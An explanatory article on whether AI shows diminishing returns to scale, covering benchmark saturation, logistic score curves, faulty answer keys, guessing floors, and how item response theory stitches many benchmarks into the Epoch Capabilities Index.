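# Benchmark saturation and stitched capability indices as evidence on returns to scale in AI

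## What does it mean to say that AI shows diminishing returns to scale?

Returns to scale in artificial intelligence (AI) are the gains in capability from training models with more computing power. AI companies have staked very large sums on these returns, and for several years observers have argued over whether the gains are shrinking. The argument is hard to settle because researchers can't measure capability directly. They infer it from test scores, which on most tests rise quickly and then level off.

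Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a broad multiple-choice quiz of general knowledge, SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real programming problems, and GPQA is a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked. Most benchmarks yield a score between 0 and 100 percent. When the leading models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes them, researchers call it saturated. On a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the host said that most benchmarks stay useful for a matter of months, and very good ones for a year or two. GPQA, which appeared at the end of 2023, lasted about two years.

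Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The numbers are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives about 4×10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3×10²³ for GPT-3 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, a little under two orders of magnitude.

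Developers also find better ways to train, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, which is called algorithmic progress. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. The Forethought essay relies on estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. The algorithmic estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated a sixfold saving each year, and any such figure depends on the scale used to measure capability.

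### Three claims under one name

People use the phrase "diminishing returns" for at least three different claims, and a good deal of the quarrelling comes from sliding between them.

The mildest is that each extra unit of compute adds less than the unit before it. This holds whenever capability grows with the logarithm of compute:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP then adds b points. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ adds another b points but takes ten times as much additional compute, so each operation adds a tenth as much as before. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest rose in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. As the Forethought essay points out, such a line amounts to "very serious diminishing returns". Scaling laws, which are statistical regularities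 linking a model's size, data and compute to its loss (a measure of its error in predicting text), also show diminishing returns. In OpenAI's original graphs from 2020, halving the loss took about a million times as much compute.

Hardly anyone disputes this per-unit claim. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats it as part of what the classical laws describe, and says the laws are ordinarily useful because they still make progress predictable. In a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, the writer Gwern said that the returns "have always diminished, right from the start". The claim is about cost. As long as developers keep multiplying their compute every year, logarithmic returns look like steady progress at a steeply rising cost.

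It is a much stronger claim that each *tenfold increase* in compute adds less than the tenfold increase before it. The line now bends even on a logarithmic axis. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example in 2023. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 percent. By extrapolation, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar model 90. The gain per tenfold step goes from ten points to five, and then to a little over three. (Record pass rates had already beaten these figures, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.)

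*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses "diminishing returns" in much the same way for the compute that a model spends while answering. It means that scores plateau, or grow only weakly, at the high end of a logarithmic compute axis. All six models reached such a plateau on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but all ten models kept improving on a set of hacking challenges. Whether returns diminish in this sense therefore depends at least partly on the test.

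Gwern gives another definition in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, where the phrase means results "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws". On this usage, a curve that flattens as the laws predict does not show diminishing returns. The question arose in November 2024 because Bloomberg had reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern's comments at Econlib list several possible explanations. The model might have learned to predict text less well than the scaling law predicted. It might have had perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute, a much smaller increase than between earlier generations, in which case modest gains were to be expected. Or it might have predicted text as well as expected but failed to improve on benchmarks, or improved in ways that users did not notice. These explanations have very different implications, and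 the rumours were too vague to show which was right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, was more certain. He wrote in Fortune (2025) that the power law had seemed to hold "for a while", but that he had always known it could not last.

For forecasting, the claim about tenfold increases matters most. Forecasters often estimate how many orders of magnitude of effective compute developers will add by some date, then assume that each will improve capability about as much as the last one did. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, three years add a little over three orders of magnitude. If returns diminish only per unit of compute, the method works, and the remaining worry is whether anyone can pay for the compute. If the gain per tenfold increase is also shrinking, the method overestimates progress, and the error grows with the forecast horizon. For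 example, if each tenfold increase adds four-fifths of what the previous one added, ten of them yield about four and a half times the first gain instead of ten times, and the total can never exceed five times the first gain.

Whether AI shows diminishing returns to scale can depend on the unit used. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law in which loss equals 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is training compute. More compute reduces the first term, called the reducible loss, but not the 1.7.

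| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Drop from the row above | Share of reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.595 | | |
| 10²² | 0.416 | 0.179 | 30% |
| 10²³ | 0.291 | 0.125 | 30% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 0.087 | 30% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 0.061 | 30% |

Each tenfold increase reduces loss by a smaller amount than the last, but by the same proportion. Which column to use depends on which one tracks what people want from a model, and more data on loss would not settle that.

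### Slower models or an exhausted test

A benchmark score that flattens on a chart poses the same problem. The models may really be improving less.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT made a careful version of this case in July 2025. They imagine a frontier developer whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, and a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 per model. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year). With these figures, the frontier developer's advantage in loss peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero, because by then even a large increase in compute reduces loss very little. The developers' MMLU scores, estimated from loss, also eventually converge. The following January, a brief from the university's digital economy initiative (MIT IDE, 2026) repeated the argument.

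A cruder version circulated after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When a journalist at the newsletter Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86 percent, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, the three scores were 0, 67 and 93.4 percent. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that smaller gains are expected on a test with a maximum score. After GPT-4's 86 percent on MMLU, GPT-5 could gain at most 14 points.

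In late 2025 Epoch AI gave a general version of this argument that scores flatten because the test is exhausted. Very bad and extremely bad models both score 0 percent, and very good and extremely good models both score 100 percent, so a benchmark can compare models only "in the middle". Models improve quickly and do not stay in that range for long. Scores would therefore trace an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends, even if capability rose at a constant rate.

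Gundlach and colleagues conceded that benchmark scores have an upper limit, and that convergence might reflect the narrowness of the task. A year later, all three returned to the question with new co-authors in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that on any measure with an upper bound, a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster than a rival's ends up with no lasting lead. A score that never falls as compute rises, and that cannot pass some limit, must settle at a value, and both developers approach it. Convergence on a percentage score is therefore guaranteed in the long run and cannot by itself be evidence of a slowdown. They add that many bounded scores have an unbounded counterpart, such as the number of nines in a model's reliability (90 percent, 99 percent, 99.9 percent), which may keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute.

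Which one matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so she will eventually find the models much alike. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can finish with tolerable reliability, and will keep noticing the difference more compute makes.

Since both readings predict a flat line on the old test, the obvious next step is to give the same models a harder one. If the old test has run out of room, models that were bunched near its top should spread apart on the new one, with gaps about as wide as those between their predecessors when the old test still had room. If the gains themselves have shrunk, the newest models should stay close together even with plenty of room above them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated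 if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling. Stagnation would not prove a slowdown either, since a noisy or defective test can produce it.

Results on the harder tests of 2025 mostly fit the view that gains looked small on older tests because models had nearly exhausted them. According to Obsolete, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent and GPT-5 Pro scored nearly 97 percent. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about in each period.

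This is decent evidence against a stall, but weaker evidence about returns to scale. Epoch AI deliberately favoured tests on which the earlier model had struggled, which nearly guaranteed room for a big gain. A good result on a harder test would not refute Gundlach and colleagues' version of the slowdown reading either. They model a more demanding task as one that needs several correct answers together. In that model, the frontier developer's advantage lasts longer on more demanding tasks, so a harder test should reopen the gap for a while.

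These comparisons also measure the gain from one product to the next without dividing it by the compute behind it. Showing that gains are shrinking requires at least two gaps, and therefore at least three models, for example each with ten times the compute of the one before. The two weaker models may be distinguishable only on an easy test and the two stronger ones only on a hard test, so comparing the gaps requires a way to compare points on one test with points on the other.

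Stitched indices attempt this with a statistical model that puts many benchmarks and many AI models on a single capability scale. AI models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together, much as item response theory, in Epoch AI's description, compares students who sat different exams. The main stitched index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI scales so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted its scale without assuming anything about how capability changes with compute or over time.

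## Why do scores on a single benchmark flatten?

Ho and colleagues left compute and time out of their model, but they still had to assume how capability turns into a score. They chose a logistic curve, which produces much of the flattening on its own. Epoch AI writes it as:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50 percent. The slope, α, sets how sharply the expected score rises with capability.

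Suppose the slope is 1 and developers add exactly one unit of capability every year.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the previous year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −3 | 5% | 3 |
| −2 | 12% | 7 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |

From the midpoint onwards, the yearly scores are 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though capability grows at a constant rate.

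The gradient of the curve is α × p × (1 − p), where α is the slope parameter and p is the score as a fraction. When α is 1, the gradient is 25 points per unit of capability at a score of 50 percent, but under 5 points at 95 percent and about 2 at 98 percent. A score rises only when a new model answers questions that the old one got wrong, and few such questions remain near the top.

Progress is also hard to see near zero, because p × (1 − p) is as small at 2 percent as at 98. When scores are that low, a better model still fails almost every question. When Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8 percent, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). On a logistic curve with slope 1, that gap of about five points equals 1.1 units of capability, as much as a rise from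 50 to 76 percent. This figure is rough, because the exam's makers had rejected every question that leading models of the time could answer, which lowered those models' scores.

Scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American school mathematics contest, have traced the whole logistic curve. GPT-4 scored 1 percent, GPT-4o 6 percent, o1 73 percent and GPT-5 91 percent. In a fit of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covered models up to September 2025, Epoch AI gave these models scores of 125.7, 129.0, 140.8 and 149.6. The contest score rose by about 1.5 percentage points per index point at first, then by 5.7, then by 2.0. Epoch AI assumed a logistic curve when it fitted the index, so this pattern doesn't independently confirm that curve, though any bounded score must flatten in some way.

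### Other causes of a plateau

A benchmark flattens sooner when its questions are similar in difficulty, which makes its slope steeper. A model needs to gain about six units of capability to climb from 5 to 95 percent if the slope is 1, but only about three if the slope is 2. If all the questions are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them in a short time. Such a test separates models very well within a narrow band of capability but hardly at all outside it. Test makers can widen the band by mixing easy and hard questions, but a test of fixed length then has fewer questions at each level of difficulty, which makes scores noisier at each level.

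Faulty questions and answer keys can stop a score short of 100 percent. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from 15 older benchmarks commonly regarded as saturated. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. One arithmetic problem, for example, contradicted itself by starting with ten cattle stalls and ending with twenty. Such faults accounted for 91 percent of the models' apparent errors on HotpotQA, a reading test, but only 5 percent on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU.

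Newer and harder benchmarks also contain grading errors. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an audit of 1,682 multiple-choice programming questions from the benchmark APTBench. In 43 percent of them, the designated answer was wrong or was not the only correct one. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, 42 to 48 percent of the five best models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding about SWE-bench Verified, which grades a model's code by running tests on it, that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

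The ceiling on a benchmark's scores can be higher than 100 percent minus its share of bad questions, because a model can learn to make the same mistakes as the answer key. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories, has wrong labels on about 10.5 percent of its documents, yet a model has scored 98.8 percent on it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) points out that this model must have reproduced most of the wrong labels. It could have learned many of them from the training data, which contains near-duplicates of about 35 percent of the test pages.

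Guessing squeezes the scale from below. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent. If g is the score from guessing and u is the ceiling, the curve becomes:

expected score = g + (u − g) × σ(α × (C − D))

With a guessing floor g of 25 percent and a ceiling u of 95 percent, every gain in capability moves the score only 70 percent as far as it would on a scale from 0 to 100. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of GPQA, when the test came out. Allowing for guesses, that means it knew about 19 percent of the answers. On a test of 198 questions, chance alone moves a score near the guessing floor by about three points, so a model that knew 4 percent of the answers would have been hard to tell from one that knew none.

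The remaining possibility is a real stall, in which C itself stops rising. On a single benchmark's chart, this can look just like the other cases. Genuine mistakes by current models aren't enough to show a stall, because the next models may not make them. In the MMLU mathematics sample, where bad questions explained so little, Vendrow and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 22 of 268 cleaned questions wrong, a score of about 92 percent, which is around where many benchmarks level off. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, got one wrong.

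### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues made the broadest attempt to count saturated benchmarks. They selected 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports on their own models, and analysed them using 14 properties related to saturation, including age, number of questions, citations, answer format, language, method of construction and known faults.

To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce:

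R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the gap is large. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, giving an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five spanned 11.4 points, giving an index of 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

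The abstract's claim that "nearly half" of the benchmarks are saturated is less certain than it sounds. The paper's definition of saturation requires scores to be near a ceiling, but its index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so any tight cluster of models counts. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves suggest is stagnation. They also calculate noise as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. A 1,000-question test therefore counts as having about 32. When they used the full number, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed, though, so it is more trustworthy than the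 count of saturated benchmarks.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age was still one of the two strongest factors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. A longer test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models produces a lower index.

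Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had only four private ones, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with free-form answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones, and those with varied wording did no better than those built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only because they were 16 months younger on average. Citations didn't predict saturation either once the analysis allowed for age. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of similar age, but the two groups differed enough in age to leave this uncertain.

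### Failures behind a near-perfect score

Models with similar scores near the top of a benchmark may still differ in how often they fail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four close variants of one task. The researchers ran 18 models on every question six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right if it tried each variant four times and had to answer correctly on all 16 attempts.

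The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. On the 16-try measure, where one failure spoils the result, they averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. Some of this drop occurs simply because more tries give a model more chances to fail. If failures occurred at random, a model with a single-try score of 97 percent would succeed on all 16 tries only about 60 percent of the time. The leading models did far better because their failures cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

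Errors in the answer key explain little of the flattening. Another AI model checked the answers marked wrong and judged only 3 percent of them possibly correct. The stricter scoring, which requires a model to be right on every try, also separates models that had looked alike. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by under 7 points on single tries and by 29 points under the stricter scoring. A benchmark can therefore be saturated under one scoring rule but not under another.

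The remaining failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Longer reasoning hardly helped there. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its 16-try score rose from 55 to nearly 98 percent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks. An average over both would not show that the model had nearly reached the maximum score on one part of the test and barely improved on the other.

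Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had failed, so the 86 percent does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. There is also no comparable human figure. People got 91 percent of the original questions right on one try, but nobody asked them to repeat the test or attempt the variants.

### Telling a ceiling from a stall

The simplest check is to replace percentages with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If scores follow a logistic curve, log-odds equal α × (C − D), so steady growth in capability gives a straight line. The steps from 50 to 73 percent, 88 to 95 percent, and 95 to 98 percent are then each about one unit.

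Log-odds have two weaknesses near the top of the scale. First, chance affects them more. On a 198-question test, their standard error is 0.14 units at a score of 50 percent and 0.33 at 95 percent. In September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard were within 0.75 points of each other at about 95 percent. That is a gap of one or two questions, which is too small to be meaningful on any scale. (Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running new models on the benchmark.) Second, log-odds assume a ceiling of 100 percent. Suppose errors in the answer key lower the real ceiling to 95 percent, and capability rises by one unit a year. The score might go from 90.5 to 93.3 to 94.4 percent. The log-odds would then rise by 0.38 in the first year and 0.19 in the second, so progress would seem to slow even though capability was rising steadily.

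The next step is therefore to audit the questions. Reading thousands of them is slow, so auditors use the models' answers to decide which ones to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answers of 114 models to find wrong labels, and 95 percent of the 200 labels it flagged most strongly were wrong. Every such search probably misses some errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a related statistical method and found 16 more invalid questions in benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues had already cleaned.

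Once we know a benchmark's error rate, we can separate the questions nobody can get right from those that are merely too hard. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, when models had solved 57 percent of them. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and assumed 10 percent to be cautious. Even allowing for that many errors, about 20 percent of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the day, so better models could still score higher.

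The most informative check is to run the same models on a harder test of roughly the same skill. If the skill is different, the result is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared GPQA saturated and reported that top models scored only around 40 percent when asked to match furniture parts to the steps in an IKEA manual. That score shows the models still had room to improve, but a test of reading diagrams can't show whether their ability to answer science questions had stopped improving.

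GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems from 2021, has a long enough history to serve as an example. The best models scored below 50 percent when it came out, according to Vendrow and colleagues. GPT-4 scored 92 percent in March 2023, and by the start of 2025 the leading models scored about 95. In log-odds, the first rise is at least 2.4 units and the second only 0.5, although the second took nearly two years. Progress on GSM8K therefore still appears to stall when converting scores to log-odds is the only adjustment.

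Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of the 300 GSM8K questions they examined, or 9 percent (their introduction gives a figure of 5 percent). The models they tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the 274 left after cleaning, so about half of the errors came from faulty questions. On average, the models lost marks on only about five of the 27 faulty questions. On the others they mostly gave the answer in the key, which is how scores could pass 91 percent even though 9 percent of the questions were faulty.

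Models could also have reached top scores early by memorising answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested this with new questions matched to GSM8K for difficulty. Some models lost up to 8 percent in accuracy, but many of the leading ones showed little sign of having memorised GSM8K.

After cleaning, the strongest models are too close to separate on GSM8K. On the much harder Mock AIME, they are far apart:

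| Model | Errors on 274 cleaned GSM8K questions | GSM8K score | Mock AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5 | 98.2% | 7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 | 98.5% | 6% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 2 | 99.3% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 1 | 99.6% | 53% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1 | 99.6% | 77% |

The difference between two errors and four could easily be luck, but a difference as large as 73 percent against 6 percent could not. So GSM8K scores were flat from late 2024 because they were already close to the maximum, even though the models were quickly getting better at mathematics. The bottom three models in the table are reasoning models, trained to work through long chains of steps before they answer, so much of the jump probably came from a new way of training rather than extra compute.

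Progress between March 2023 and August 2024 is harder to judge. OpenAI's score on Mock AIME rose from 1 percent with GPT-4 to 6 percent with GPT-4o. That is a gain of nearly two units in log-odds, but it rests on a handful of correct answers. GSM8K was already too easy for these models and Mock AIME was still too hard, so neither test measured their improvement well. Measuring it requires a test of intermediate difficulty, linked to the other two.

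## How are many benchmarks joined into one scale?

Examination boards had to link tests of different difficulty long before AI developers did. A student who scores 70 on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 85 on an easy exam. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical description of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), traces item response theory to educational testing. The theory is used to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of who answered what correctly. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess, where puzzles can have ratings just as players do. A puzzle that strong players fail must be hard, and a player who solves hard puzzles must be strong.

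In Epoch AI's version, AI models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

This is the previous section's formula for a single test, with subscripts added for model m and benchmark b. The subscripts join the tests together. Each model has one capability, which has to account for its scores on every benchmark it takes. Each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, which apply to every model. If a model could have a separate capability for each benchmark, its score on one test would give no information about any other. Real models have uneven skills, so a single number is only an approximation.

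### Linking two tests

Suppose two tests, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 1. The log-odds of a model's score on either test then equal the model's capability minus that test's difficulty.

| | Easy test | Log-odds | Hard test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | +2 | 12% | −2 |
| Model B | 98% | +4 | 50% | 0 |

Model A's ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the two tests are 4 units apart. Model B's ability equals the hard test's difficulty, which puts it 2 units above Model A. This 2-unit gap gives Model B a lead of 10 percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

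The calculation needs only three of these four scores. A's two scores and B's score on the hard test fix every capability and difficulty, and they imply that B should score 98 percent on the easy test, which it does. Real data contain many conflicts that no set of capabilities and difficulties can fit exactly. If B had scored 80 percent on the easy test, for example, the best fit would have missed each of the four scores a little.

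The link also lets us compare models that have no test in common. Suppose Model X took only the easy test and scored 50 percent, while Model Y took only the hard test and scored 88 percent. X is level with the easy test, and Y is 2 units above the hard one. Since the tests are 4 units apart, Y is 6 units above X. This conclusion depends entirely on A and B, the models that took both tests. If A's 12 percent on the hard test was a fluke, the distance between the tests is wrong, and so is every comparison across them. A comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may pass through several such links, and each adds some error.

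In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, links two mathematics benchmarks from the previous section. At its medium reasoning setting, it scored 78 percent on OTIS Mock AIME and 19 percent on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, FrontierMath would be about 2.7 units harder than OTIS Mock AIME.

Slopes vary in practice, though. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In the current version of the ECI, dated November 2026, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep.

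| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of the curve, a gain of ten percentage points represents about 5 ECI points on WeirdML but about 2 on ARC-AGI. Comparing progress on the two tests in percentage points would therefore suggest that models were learning to do visual puzzles much faster than machine-learning tasks, even though the whole difference could come from the slopes. ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes it better for ranking two models that are both near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a much wider range.

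In the table, log-odds rise by about 0.8 on WeirdML and about 2.0 on ARC-AGI between ECI 140 and 150. Both increases are between the same two models, so the capability gap is the same and ARC-AGI's slope must be about two and a half times as steep as WeirdML's. We can calculate this ratio from the scores alone, but not either slope, because that would require knowing how many units of capability separate the two models, and nobody has defined a unit yet.

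### Fitting 38 benchmarks at once

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues applied the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which it runs consistently. The rest came from outside sources, whose testing conditions often varied from model to model. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different conditions, the researchers used the highest. They left out systems that developers had built specifically for a single benchmark, since these would have inflated capability estimates and provided few links between tests.

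The researchers ended up with 1,324 scores. A complete table of 179 models by 38 benchmarks would have 6,802, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. Such gaps are normal for AI benchmarks, because people rarely run a new model on a 2019 test that it will certainly ace, or a 2023 model on a test that it will certainly fail. To ensure enough links, the researchers dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, the overall results changed little, but more models had implausible positions on the scale.

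The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. It uses least squares, adjusting all of these numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The calculation takes a few seconds. The researchers also added regularization, a small penalty for extreme values. Without a penalty of this kind, the shape of the curve would create a problem for any model that scored 100 percent on every test it took. Raising its estimated capability would always improve the fit slightly, so the best estimate would be infinite.

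Even so, the scores can't determine all 255 numbers. Take a model with a capability of 2 and a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The expected score is σ(1), or 73 percent. Now add 10 to both the capability and the difficulty. The difference between them is still 1, so the expected score is still 73 percent. Or double both numbers and halve the slope:

0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1

The prediction is again the same. Making either change to every model and benchmark at once leaves the whole fit exactly as good as before. The data therefore don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is, so the researchers have to choose both, as the makers of thermometers had to choose a zero and the size of a degree.

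Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, as the reference benchmark and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from the data, about one for every five scores. A capability of 0 means an expected score of 50 percent on WinoGrande, and a capability of 1 means 73 percent. On this raw scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the reference changed the estimated capabilities very little.

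Percentage differences between scores depend on where the zero is set. It makes no sense to call GPT-5, at 2.65, "66 percent more capable" than GPT-4, at 1.60, because a different reference test would have produced a different percentage. Comparisons between gaps avoid this particular problem. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it would still be halfway after any change of zero or unit. Ho and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of familiar jumps, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though they admit that people's intuitions about the size of that jump are vague.

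The ECI uses the same approach with a different zero point and unit, and Epoch AI keeps adding data to it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the paper's raw scale and were 23.9 points apart in the 2025 ECI fit mentioned earlier. One raw unit therefore equals roughly 23 ECI points. The conversion isn't exact because the two fits used somewhat different data.

Predicting the scores from one number per model gave a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical miss of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell an old model from a new one, but much too coarse to separate close rivals on one or two tests. A cruder curve, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, fitted the data about equally well. The predictions were better for benchmarks with more data. The fit explained 71 percent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for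 those with more than 40.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new test, so nearly all of its scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve, where very different difficulties predict almost the same score. A test on which every model scores between 0 and 3 percent is clearly hard, but it might be slightly beyond the best models or far beyond them. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates these difficulties. The estimate should improve once some model scores 30 or 40 percent. That may also change the fitted scores of models that nobody has retested, because all the numbers depend on one another.

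### The November 2026 version of the index

The paper's error bars show how far an estimate can move before the overall fit gets 5 percent worse. They give a sense of which estimates are fragile, but they aren't probabilities, so a reader can't use them to judge how likely it is that one model is really better than another.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed the ECI to a Bayesian method, which they describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a range of values each unknown number might plausibly have before anyone looks at the data. It then works out how probable the actual scores would be under each combination of values and uses this to update the prior, producing a probability distribution for every capability and every difficulty. The formula that links capability to expected score did not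 change.

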